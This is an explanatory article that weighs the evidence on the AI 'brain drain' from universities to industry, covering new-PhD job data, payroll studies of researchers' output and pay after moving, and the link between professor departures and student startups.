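# How far industry draws AI researchers out of universities: the evidence

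## Where AI researchers and new PhDs work

Most artificial intelligence research takes place in universities and companies, and the companies hire heavily from the universities, a movement commonly called a brain drain. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of new PhDs in AI-relevant subjects took private-sector jobs in 2023, a far higher share than two decades earlier.

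When AI researchers leave universities for companies, people worry about the effects on teaching and openness. Universities train the people companies later hire, so a university that loses its teachers eventually produces fewer researchers for anybody. Academics normally publish their findings, and they can call a company's system unsafe or biased without risking their salary. Company researchers do some of this too, but at their employer's discretion.

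The stock of AI researchers is where all of them work at one time, while a flow is the number who move, or who take a first job, in a year. Fortune's 70% is a flow, and the university sector can grow even when the flow into companies is high. For example, a department of 30 professors who each stay for 30 years has to hire one professor a year to keep its size. If it awards 15 PhDs a year, 14 of those graduates (93%) can go to companies without the department losing a post.

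In the United States and Canada, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose while the faculty of computing departments also grew. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), reports that 40.9% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022. Over the same years, computing faculty grew by 42.4%, from 6,138 to 8,738. Tenure-track posts, which are permanent or can become so, grew by 31%.

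Both series come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks PhD-granting computing departments each year about their staff and graduates. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) lists 184 departments replying in 2011 and 182 in 2022, so extra replies do not explain the growth. The 70.7% figure does not show that universities are shrinking, although the faculty figures cover all of computing and AI groups may have fared worse than the rest.

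In a study of payroll records, covered in the next section, 68% of the AI researchers tracked work in industry. That is close to Fortune's 70% but measures something else. A stock figure like this also doesn't show how many researchers left universities, because companies could reach such a share by recruiting people who never held a university post.

### The 2023 article in *Science*

The best-known numbers come from *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 policy article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech. They argue that companies now dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs, and that this dominance has begun to show in the results.

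Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They also report that companies' hiring of AI research faculty rose eightfold after 2006, far faster than the total number of computer science research faculty. The chart behind the eightfold figure runs to 2018 and sets the 2006 level at one, so it shows growth but not headcount, and a rise from one hire a year to eight would look the same as a rise from 100 to 800. They quote Abhinay Muthoo, a dean at Warwick University, from a 2018 newspaper report: "The top tech firms are sucking the juice from the universities".

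Their evidence on computing power is stronger. They use the number of parameters in a model, the values adjusted during training, as a proxy for it. In 2021, company models for image classification were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Canada's national research computing platform provides more direct evidence of a shortage. Academic demand for its graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of that demand. In 2021, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

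Leading AI results moved to industry after computing power did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, a company alone or together with a university held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. A paper by five academics and one company engineer counts as industry's under this definition, but Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that other definitions give similar results.

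Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson are concerned about research in the public interest, because companies have reason to work on what is profitable, which often but not always serves the public. They compare the situation with that of drug companies, whose investment neglects the needs of poorer countries. They think AI does not divide, as other disciplines do, into basic research for universities and applications for industry, so whoever dominates the applied work also steers the basic research. For example, researchers at Google Brain developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and this basic advance went into products almost at once.

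They also don't expect regulation to fill the gap by itself. An outside auditor needs access to company systems or the means to build comparable ones, and some abilities and faults appear only in models too large for academics to train. Their example of useful scrutiny is the 2018 work by Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru that documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition. The example is slightly awkward because Gebru worked at Microsoft at the time.

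They propose public computing for academics, like the planned National AI Research Resource in the United States, and public datasets, particularly where no company has a commercial interest. They also want money to keep leading researchers in universities, and point to the Canada Research Chairs, a programme that provides salaries and research funds. Countries that cannot afford the necessary scale alone could pool their resources. The goal is for universities to have enough capacity to audit company models or build alternatives, not to carry out any particular share of AI research. By that standard, a falling share matters only if too few capable people remain to do this work.

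Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson describe trends in a three-page article. They do not estimate what universities would have produced had companies hired fewer people, so their figures cannot show how industry hiring has affected university output. Their data on new PhDs end in 2020.

### New PhDs since 2010

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the count of new AI PhDs to 2024, again using the Taulbee Survey, and the last two years break the pattern. The table gives selected years, and its last column shows industry's share of the graduates who went to one of the three sectors.

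| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49.4% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 62.6% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 69.9% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77.3% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 71.6% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65.2% |

The row for 2020 matches the "almost 70%" in *Science*, so the two series very probably share a source. If they do, industry's share rose from 21% in 2004 to 49% in 2010, more than half of the whole rise to 2020, before deep learning became the field's leading method. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson link the shift towards industry to deep learning, but the timing only partly fits that explanation.

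Academia's share of new AI PhDs fell from 47% in 2010 to 22% in 2022, but the number going into academia rose slightly, from 72 to 79, after dipping to 42 in 2015. Over the same twelve years, the yearly total of new AI PhDs grew by 208 and the number going into industry grew by 204. Academia's share fell because almost all the growth went to industry, not because fewer new PhDs went into academia.

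Between 2022 and 2024 the total rose by 80. Academia accounted for 66 of the increase, industry for 8 and government for 6. Industry's share fell back to its level in 2017, when companies hired 116 of 178.

Stanford HAI's text is less precise than its chart. The online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says "All of the growth" went to academia, but academia accounted for 66 of the increase of 80. The summary also describes industry's share as flat, although the share fell while the number stayed flat. The full chapter describes academia's share as "nearly doubling" since 2022. The number going to academia did nearly double, from 79 to 145, but academia's share rose by half or a little more.

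The chapter also gives two figures for the share of graduates who went into industry in 2024, 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart. Both are correct, but they use different totals. The 288 graduates who went into industry are 65% of the 442 who went to the three sectors, and 62.75% of 459, which includes 17 graduates outside those sectors. The tables of Siek and Batten list eight of the 17 as self-employed, five as unemployed and four as "other".

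The size of the fall from the peak depends on the base. Stanford HAI's 77% for 2022 uses the narrow base, 280 of 362. On the wide base, the 2022 figure is 70.7%, or 280 of about 396. Industry's share therefore fell 12 points on the narrow base, from 77.3% to 65.2%, and 8 points on the wide base, from 70.7% to 62.75%. Comparing 77% with 62.75% mixes the two bases and overstates the fall, at more than 14 points. The narrow base gives the larger drop because the group outside the three sectors halved, from about 34 people to 17.

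Stanford HAI concludes that the new figures challenge the idea of an "exodus of experts" from academia. Two years earlier, it had taken a single year's rise of 5.3 points in industry's share as a sign of "an intensifying brain drain". Both conclusions rely heavily on very few years of data.

### The jobs behind the totals, and the departments that reply

An academic job need not be a lasting one. Siek and Batten break down the 145 AI graduates who entered academia in 2024:

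| First academic job, 2024 | New AI PhDs |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral post | 62 |
| Tenure-track post | 38 |
| Research post | 21 |
| Teaching post | 15 |
| Job in another computing department | 9 |

Postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs, make up 43% of the total. Only about one in twelve of the 442 graduates went straight into a job that can lead to a permanent professorship. Of the 288 company jobs, 213 were research jobs, so most of those who went into industry continued to do research.

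A graduate's first job is a poor guide to where they will work five years later. Someone who was a postdoc in 2024 may well work for a company by now. People can also move back to universities, though fewer seem to. Stanford HAI found that 7% of new computing faculty in 2022 came from industry, compared with 13% in 2019. The survey also covers only two countries and doesn't measure the quality of graduates. If companies hired the best tenth of every graduating class, universities could gain in numbers and still lose the people the brain-drain claim is about.

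Chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point fall in groups this small if the graduates were a random sample (the standard error of the difference is about three points), but they are not one. Departments fill in the survey on their graduates' behalf, and the share that respond fell from 74% in 2010 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2024. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% for US institutions, while the federal survey of new doctorates gets responses from more than 90% of graduates.

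Even the departments that replied omitted the jobs of 27% of all new computing PhDs for 2024 and the specialties of 545 of 2,352. They reported another 545 as AI specialists, and some of the graduates with no specialty listed surely belong in that group too.

The Computing Research Association warns in the methods section of its *Taulbee Survey 2025* that larger and more research-intensive departments may reply more consistently, and that changes in who replies can account for part of an apparent trend. For example, if departments that send many graduates to companies stopped replying, industry's share would fall even if graduates' choices stayed the same. The association now bases most of its trends on a fixed group of departments that have reported every year since 2020. The response rate rose to 62% in 2025 only because the association invited fewer departments, 226 compared with 314 the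 year before. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141.

The fixed group of departments allows a check on the swing towards academia, but only for computing as a whole. According to the Computing Research Association, 63.1% of the group's US graduates with known jobs went into industry in 2022, 60.0% a year later and only 54.8% the year after that. Because the same departments are counted each year, the fall in computing was probably real and not caused by changes in which departments replied.

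The share of new PhDs going into industry also fell across computing as a whole. Hazenbush (2024), in *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment*, reported that 62.5% of all new computing PhDs from the academic year 2021–22 went into North American industry, compared with 57.5% of those from 2022–23. Siek and Batten report 54.3% for 2023–24. That is a drop of about 8 points in two years, the same as for AI graduates on the wide base. Weaker hiring by technology companies is a plausible explanation, but the survey does not record reasons.

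In 2025 industry's share in the fixed group climbed back to 61.4%, and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. Whether AI graduates followed is unknown, because the Computing Research Association's list of tables for the 2025 edition no longer includes one that breaks down jobs by specialty. It would be surprising if AI graduates had gone the other way, since AI is the largest specialty, with more than a quarter of the doctorates whose area departments reported in 2022–23. Stanford HAI's case against the brain drain rests on a series that ends when industry's share for computing as a whole was at its lowest.

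The number of professors has also begun to fall. In departments that report every year, the Computing Research Association found 6.6% fewer assistant professors, 1.1% fewer associate professors and 5.4% fewer full professors in 2025. Moves to industry do not seem to be the main cause. They made up 7.5% of the faculty losses that departments reported that year, while retirements made up 39%, according to the association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*.

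## Payroll records of researchers who move to companies

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked scientific papers to US payroll records and tracked 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. This let them follow careers, which a survey of first jobs cannot do.

Earlier studies mostly relied on the employer that authors name on their papers. This works badly for tracking moves to companies, because people who join companies publish less. If a researcher leaves a university and never publishes again, it is impossible to tell from her papers whether she joined Google or retired. Payroll records continue to cover her for as long as she earns a wage.

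The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a publications database, and the wages from state unemployment insurance records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector employment. The two sources share no identifier, so Akcigit and colleagues first searched Census Bureau files for people with the author's name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. This often produced several candidates, so they then found the institution in the bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate who had held a job there within two years of the paper. This matched 63% of author–paper pairs, and the rate hardly changed over the period.

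They define AI researchers broadly, as anyone whose most frequent field of publication is AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation. They also define "industry" broadly, as every employer other than a university, college or business school, including hospitals and non-profit institutes. They classify people by their highest-paid job.

### Growth in both sectors

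Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number of AI researchers in academia grew from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. As with new PhDs, academia's share fell because industry grew faster.

The same counts roughly show how much of industry's growth came from university jobs. Of the 42,000 people in the records over the two decades, 28,000 worked in industry and 20,500 in academia, so about 6,500 must have worked in both. Even if all of them had moved from a university to industry, they would be less than a quarter of those who worked in industry. Many of the rest surely trained at universities without being counted there, because some PhD stipends don't appear in payroll records and nobody counts as a researcher before their first paper. But most of the shift in the stock of researchers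 toward industry came from people who had no university job to leave, at least during these years.

Industry's share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32%, much less than its share of researchers. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. The shares of papers and researchers imply that the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic at the start of the period and about 22% as many at the end. One likely reason is that people who meet the definition of a researcher are never removed from the count. Someone who published one machine-learning paper as a student and has written software for a bank since then still counts toward industry's 68% share of researchers.

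### Who leaves

The share of AI academics who leave for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Younger people account for nearly all of this movement. The rate rose from about 4.4% to 6.6% among those under 40, and from 0.8% to 1.1% among those aged 40 and over. About 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later, so a fair number probably went back.

Some of these exits are students graduating, because "academia" includes PhD students who earn a wage as teaching or research assistants. A student who finishes and joins Amazon counts the same as a professor who resigns, and Akcigit and colleagues do not separate the two groups. The rate for people over 40, 1.1% a year, is probably a better guide to how often established professors leave. Leavers over 45 were much less likely than younger ones to join the information sector and tended to go into health care.

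After 2017 the growth came from moves to incumbent firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as companies more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. The yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to such firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. They link the change to the transformer, published in 2017, which gave an advantage to companies that already had data and computing power. The timing fits, but the definition of an incumbent may account for some of the rise. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so moves there could start to count as moves to an incumbent even if researchers' choices had not changed. Meta, founded in 2004, is too young to qualify at any point in the data.

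More recent evidence supports the idea that hiring is becoming concentrated. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that the top firms take a rising share of AI hires, although it studies movement between companies.

The median age of industry's researchers also fell from 39 to 37, while the median in academia stayed at 42. Women's share rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry. The US-born share of industry's AI researchers fell from 51% in the first decade to 45% in the second, although their number more than doubled.

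### Pay

In 2001 the threshold for the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry was $595,000, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 it was $1.94 million. The academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew by 400%, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists of all fields, the same gap grew by 75%. These figures understate pay at the top of industry because they leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

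Few researchers can expect such sums, since the top 1% of AI researchers in industry is only a couple of hundred people. The threshold for the top 10% more than doubled in industry, from $236,300 to $517,300, but barely changed in academia, from $183,500 to $185,700.

Average pay for academic AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the fall largely to a growing number of PhD students and adjunct teachers, who earn less and whose stipends the records may only partly capture. Professors' pay therefore did not necessarily fall by that much.

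Pay and departures from universities rose over the same decade, but so did companies' advantage in computing power. The payroll records cannot show how much of the movement was due to pay and how much to computing power.

Some academics earn money from companies without leaving their universities. The share of AI academics with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures hardly changed among scientists generally. The increase among AI academics is modest, but the records omit consulting and contract work, which is probably how many professors work for companies.

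### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues used an event study to examine how researchers' output changes when they switch employers. They lined researchers up by the date of their move, which fell between 2004 and 2018, and compared the years before and after. One group left academia for industry, and the comparison group moved from one university to another.

Akcigit and colleagues counted researchers as leavers only if they spent the four years before the move in academia, and the year of the move and the next three outside it. The comparison group had to stay in academia for all eight years. They discarded the year just before the move, because people looking for a new job may work less at their old one, and used the second year before the move as the baseline. The analysis therefore covers three years before the move, the year of the move and three years after.

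For each year, they estimated how much the gap between the groups had changed since the baseline, comparing people of the same age and main field in the same calendar year. Measuring each person against their own earlier record removes lasting differences between individuals, and using a comparison group removes the changes that normally accompany a job move.

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient *b* stands for a proportional change of e^*b* − 1. Three years after the move the coefficient for papers is −1.04. Since e^−1.04 is about 0.35, leavers published about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the path of the comparison group. For patents the coefficient is 1.84, which is 6.3 times as many, or 530% more. For earnings it is 0.49, or 63% more. Converted in the same way, the estimates for each year are:

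| Years after the move | Papers | Patents | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | +242% | +34% |
| 1 | −49% | +1,233% | +45% |
| 2 | −59% | +639% | +57% |
| 3 | −65% | +530% | +63% |

The drop in papers is gradual, as expected if researchers spend their first year or two in industry publishing work they did at the university. The decline had not levelled off by the third year.

The increase in patents is small in absolute terms. Leavers started from an average of 0.06 patents and 2.09 papers a year, so the estimates amount to roughly 0.3 more patents and 1.4 fewer papers per person per year. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about twice as many patents to about 18 times as many, whereas the interval for papers runs from 57% to 71% fewer.

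Comparing movers with other movers is sensible, because a comparison with people who stayed put would mix the effect of industry with existing differences between people who change jobs and people who don't. But the two groups of movers differed considerably. At the baseline, those who changed universities published 3.39 papers a year and those who left for industry published 2.09, and the leavers earned about 37% less. On these averages, the 63% gain did little more than bring the leavers' pay level with that of the people who changed universities.

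The method still works if the two groups differ in level, as long as they were following the same trend, and Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the trends diverged before the move. However, they could check only a few years, and such a check cannot detect a change of plan that comes with the move itself. Someone who is tired of writing papers has a good reason to leave a university. Part of the 65% may reflect a decision to write less, and would have appeared in some form whoever the next employer was. The estimate also excludes people who soon returned to academia and presumably resumed publishing.

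### A check with different data

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar drop. It matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science conference papers to their online professional profiles, and compared those who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, those who joined the companies were publishing 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than expected from the comparison with the tenure-track group.

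In the study by Miserocchi and colleagues, researchers who moved to industry had published more before moving than the comparison group, especially in AI. This is the reverse of the payroll result. The difference could be due to the samples, since Akcigit and colleagues count moves to any employer outside higher education, while Miserocchi and colleagues count only moves to six companies that can hire whomever they want. The largest technology companies do recruit strong publishers, although the average researcher who leaves is not a star.

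Companies also recruit researchers at least partly because of their publications. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, makes both accepted and rejected papers public, along with the referees' scores. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose first submission was accepted with authors whose submission was not, weighting the second group so that its scores and careers resembled the first's. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Among students and postdocs, this effect lasted only for men. Women with an accepted paper were more likely to get a tenure-track job.

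Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are "missing" because researchers chose one of these companies over academia. They advise caution, since researchers might have increased their output in the hope of being hired. Another problem is that tenure-track posts are limited, and when one candidate goes to Google, the university normally hires another, who also writes papers. The public loses only the difference between the two candidates' output, which must be much smaller than everything the first would have written.

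Researchers who joined the six companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but more likely to publish an AI paper that ranked in the most-cited 10%. Their highly cited work in other areas of computer science declined.

### What papers and patents leave out

Akcigit and colleagues interpret the fall in papers and rise in patents as a shift "from open science toward proprietary innovation". Such a shift is plausible, but neither papers nor patents are a good measure of how much knowledge reaches the public. A patent restricts who may use an invention but also makes a description of it public. Companies patent things that a university group would not have, so more patents need not mean more inventions. Some company researchers release software or models that thousands of others build on, and some do secret work that appears in neither count.

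Companies may also be changing where they publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has declined by 14% since 2020, and suggests that large companies increasingly use their own channels. A count of conference papers may miss technical reports that are freely available on company websites.

Akcigit and colleagues do not estimate the best division of researchers between universities and companies, so their findings do not show whether the movement is harmful. Estimating that division would require a model of how each sector produces knowledge and what the knowledge is worth. A researcher who writes one fewer paper but improves a product that millions use could be doing either more good or less than before.

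Their data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the hiring that followed. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, describes computer science professors leaving for AI companies faster in 2026. It names professors but doesn't give an exit rate.

### Whether the research itself changes

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used the affiliations on researchers' publications to track their moves. They found that more researchers moved from universities to companies than the other way, though a fair number did move back. Elite institutions lost the most. Researchers who joined companies were cited more at first, but the advantage faded.

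*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later study by Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their work tended to be less novel and have less impact after the move. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on scientific progress, reports that the study used 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, and that the decline grows with time spent in industry.

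Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite about impact in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. They sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether the authors were all academics, all company employees or a mixture. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited tenth than those by academic teams. Companies also produced 25 leading models in 2022, compared with two from academic teams.

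The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues compare teams, while Jurowetzki and Hain follow individuals. If companies hire the most-cited people, company papers can receive more citations than university papers even though each recruit is cited less after moving. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for researchers' moves, and that most industry scientists trained in academia.

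The studies agree that academic papers are more novel than company papers. Liang and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references is, and in 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Academic teams still scored higher after adjustments for field, team size and seniority. Mixed teams scored much like company teams overall, but their papers were more novel when the senior author was an academic, which suggests that who directs the work matters more than who takes part. An unusual combination of references is not necessarily a good new idea, and academic papers with high scores did not attract more citations later.

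The drop in novelty after a move is therefore the best evidence here that industry changes what people work on, because it comes from comparing researchers with their earlier selves. But it is measured from published papers, which have the weakness that payroll records were meant to overcome. Researchers who stop publishing disappear from the comparison, and those who continue can publish only what their employer allows. Novelty would also appear to drop if companies kept their most original work secret.

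## Professors who leave and the students who come after them

The payroll records do not separate professors who resign from students who graduate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Gofman and Jin counted only professors. They found 211 at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018, then examined whether the universities that lost them later produced fewer founders of AI startups.

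### Finding the professors

No register records when a professor takes a company job, so Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn, where people post their own career histories. They searched Google for LinkedIn profiles containing "Professor" and a term such as "machine learning". They also looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for three large AI conferences. The two searches produced 14,532 profiles. They removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post and read the remaining 4,086 profiles for signs of a company job.

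Of the 211 professors, 141 gave up their university posts (full departures), and 70 took company posts but kept a university affiliation (partial departures). Companies hired 149 of the professors, and the other 62 founded startups. Of the total, 143 were tenured, meaning associate or full professors. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most professors, 16, all of them tenured.

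Gofman and Jin found one departure in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. The 84 universities in their main analysis had a total of about 600 AI professors in an average year from 2010 to 2018, so 40 departures are roughly 7%, or less if the faculty had grown by then. The payroll records give a rate of only 1.1% for academics aged 40 and over. The rates differ partly because a third of Gofman and Jin's departures are partial. Gofman and Jin also study a narrower group, since their faculty counts come from CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their publications at leading conferences. Companies probably recruit hardest among people who publish at those conferences.

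Departing professors' share of their universities' AI citations rose from about 5% in 2005–2011 to almost 19% in 2018. This average covers only universities that lost a professor that year, of which there were 21 in 2018, so North American universities as a whole lost much less than 19%. It also doesn't show that companies hired the most-cited professors. The 21 universities lost about two professors each, and in a group of ten, two professors with average citations would account for a fifth of the total. The lost share also includes the citations of professors who only partially left.

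Gofman and Jin's LinkedIn sample misses some professors. When they checked it against the websites of Stanford, MIT, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, San Diego, it included 95 of 133 AI professors, or 71%. If leavers were missing at the same rate, the true number of departures would be close to 300. But the websites list people who still have a post there, so the check is little help in estimating how many of those who left completely are missing. People with company jobs may well be more likely to have a LinkedIn profile.

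### Fewer founders and less money

To compare departments of different sizes, Gofman and Jin divided the number of AI professors who left a university each year by the number it had. They averaged this ratio over years one to three before a student's graduation, years four to six, and all six years. Averaging allows for imprecise departure dates, since a professor may take leave or start a company well before resigning.

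The students are 504 people who graduated from the 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI startups, on average 2.4 years after graduating, according to Crunchbase, a database of young companies. The average university produced 0.67 of these founders a year, and at least half of the university-year pairs had none.

The regression tests whether a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual. University effects remove lasting differences between universities, such as the many founders Stanford produces every year regardless of who leaves. Year effects remove whatever all universities share in a given year, such as a boom in AI investment or the shorter time that 2018 graduates had to start a company. Gofman and Jin also control for changes in the rank of the computer science department.

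The table gives their estimates for tenured departures, with standard errors in brackets. Outcomes are on a logarithmic scale, and founders of other information-technology (IT) startups serve as a comparison.

| Time before graduation | AI founders | Other IT founders | Funding of AI startups | Funding of other IT startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 years | −3.90 (1.07) | −3.00 (2.39) | −18.92 (5.82) | 0.23 (4.84) |
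| 1–3 years | −0.82 (0.58) | −0.14 (1.25) | −7.90 (3.60) | 5.02 (3.39) |

A one-standard-deviation increase in tenured departures is associated with about 5% fewer graduates founding AI startups. The 5% applies to the number of founders plus one, because the data contain many zeros and zero has no logarithm. At the average of 0.67 founders, this is a drop of about 0.08 founders a year, or one founder every 13 years.

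The estimated fall in funding is larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before graduation is associated with about 20% less early funding (everything up to the first large investment round), or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million. The estimate is based on only 238 founder-startup pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

Gofman and Jin's regression shows a significant fall in funding for more recent departures, which they put at 17%, although their introduction says these departures have no significant effect. They attribute the fall to master's students, whose courses last a year or two, so a professor who left three years before they graduated had gone before they arrived. When master's students are excluded, the estimate grows in size, from −7.9 to −11.1. It loses significance only because the sample shrinks to 138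 pairs and the standard error more than doubles.

The number of founders fell mainly after deep-learning professors left. These professors made up 43% of leavers, and the coefficient for their departures is −9.1, compared with −1.5 for other AI professors. Tenured departures outside the ten highest-ranked computer science departments made almost no measurable difference. Most of the fall was among founders with master's degrees or PhDs, while the estimates for those with only a bachelor's degree are smaller and not significant. The estimated effect of untenured professors' departures is also not significant, but it is so imprecise that these departures could matter as much as tenured ones.

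These findings cover an earlier period than the headline count. The students graduated between 2010 and 2018, so the window of four to six years before graduation runs from 2004 to 2014. The estimates for that window therefore exclude the 80 departures of 2017 and 2018, more than a third of the total.

### What one departure would imply

Suppose a department with 20 AI professors loses one tenured professor in a three-year window. The ratio is 1/20 in one year and zero in the other two, so the measure is about 0.017. With the funding coefficient of −18.92, the predicted change is e^(−18.92 × 0.017) − 1, or about 27% less funding. For a department of seven, the average size in the sample, the measure is 0.048 and the same formula gives 59% less.

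Gofman and Jin make neither calculation, and the 59% is hard to believe. It would mean that losing one professor in seven more than halves the money that founders raise years later, although many of them never met that professor. The formula gives such results because the standard deviation behind the 20% figure is only 0.012, which corresponds to a department of 28 losing one professor in three years. The smallest possible loss for a department of seven is four times as large. Few universities in the data had losses on that scale, so there is little evidence that the same relationship holds there.

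As a robustness check, Gofman and Jin ran a simpler regression that only compares universities that lost at least one tenured professor in the window with those that lost none. Converted to a percentage, the estimate is 47% less funding, with a confidence interval from 15% to 67%. The data are much stronger evidence that funding fell than that it fell by any particular amount.

### Other explanations

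Professors choose when to leave and where from, so something else could drive both the departures and the drop in startups. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that students learn less about AI once the experts have gone. They point out that 26% of AI founders have PhDs, compared with 9% of other IT founders, and that more educated founders raise more money. They also argue from timing, since students who arrived after a professor had left seem to be affected most. The timing argument fits undergraduates and master's students, but it fits PhD students less well. A PhD often takes five years or more, so a departure four to six years before graduation often comes after a PhD student has arrived.

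Most of the AI founders (87%) set up their companies in a different city from their university, and the fall is at least as large among them as among those who stayed. This is good evidence against the explanation that a local downturn both drove professors away and discouraged startups.

A shock to the whole university, such as a budget cut, should also harm other IT startups. The estimated effect on their funding is close to zero, which is good evidence against such a shock. The evidence from the number of founders is much weaker. The estimate for other IT founders, −3.0, is not far from the −3.9 for AI founders, and is insignificant mainly because it is less precise. Neither comparison can rule out a problem confined to the AI group. A group that loses a large grant may lose professors and train its students less well, even if the departures do not directly affect the students.

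Gofman and Jin tested whether good students avoid universities that have lost AI professors. They identified 424 AI PhD students who won prestigious fellowships within two years of enrolling, and found no fewer of them at universities with recent departures. This is a fairly direct test for PhD students, but PhD students are only a quarter of the founders, and talent for research is not the same as talent for starting companies.

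Professors might instead take their best students with them. If so, recent departures should matter most, because those professors knew the students, but they matter less than earlier ones. Gofman and Jin also found that student founders were not significantly fewer where departed professors' startups had raised more money to hire people. This test covers only the 62 professors who founded startups. For the 149 who joined companies, the evidence is mostly the timing of departures, but a professor who runs a company laboratory can keep recruiting from their old department for years.

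The test for lost investor contacts is the weakest because it assumes that professors mostly know local investors. Gofman and Jin reason that if lost contacts were the cause, local startups would suffer more than others, and they find that local startups do not. But a prominent professor in Pittsburgh may well know investors in California.

Rising demand for AI skills is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies could hire professors from the strongest deep-learning departments first and those departments' graduates a few years later, which would reduce the number of startups even if the students had learned just as much. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters already know the top departments and would not need four to six years to find their students. But the delay may have occurred because companies wanted far more deep-learning graduates in 2016 than in 2011.

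If lost knowledge is the cause, a good replacement should repair the damage. Gofman (2021) reported some support for this in *The AI brain drain*, from follow-up work on the first draft. When universities hired a replacement with similar credentials, the departure had no measurable effect on startups. The effect was larger when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked institution.

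Gofman also reported that partial departures did more harm than full ones. A professor who keeps the post has less time for students and prevents the university from hiring a full-time successor. But the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep an affiliation, so the greater harm may be due to their prominence. The 2022 paper includes neither the replacement test nor the comparison of full and partial departures, so both results need confirmation.

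Startups are a narrow measure of education, since a graduate who stays in research instead of founding a company counts as a loss. Gofman and Jin did not measure the quality of teaching or research. They also did not weigh the missing student startups against the companies founded by the 62 professors.

### Departures since 2018

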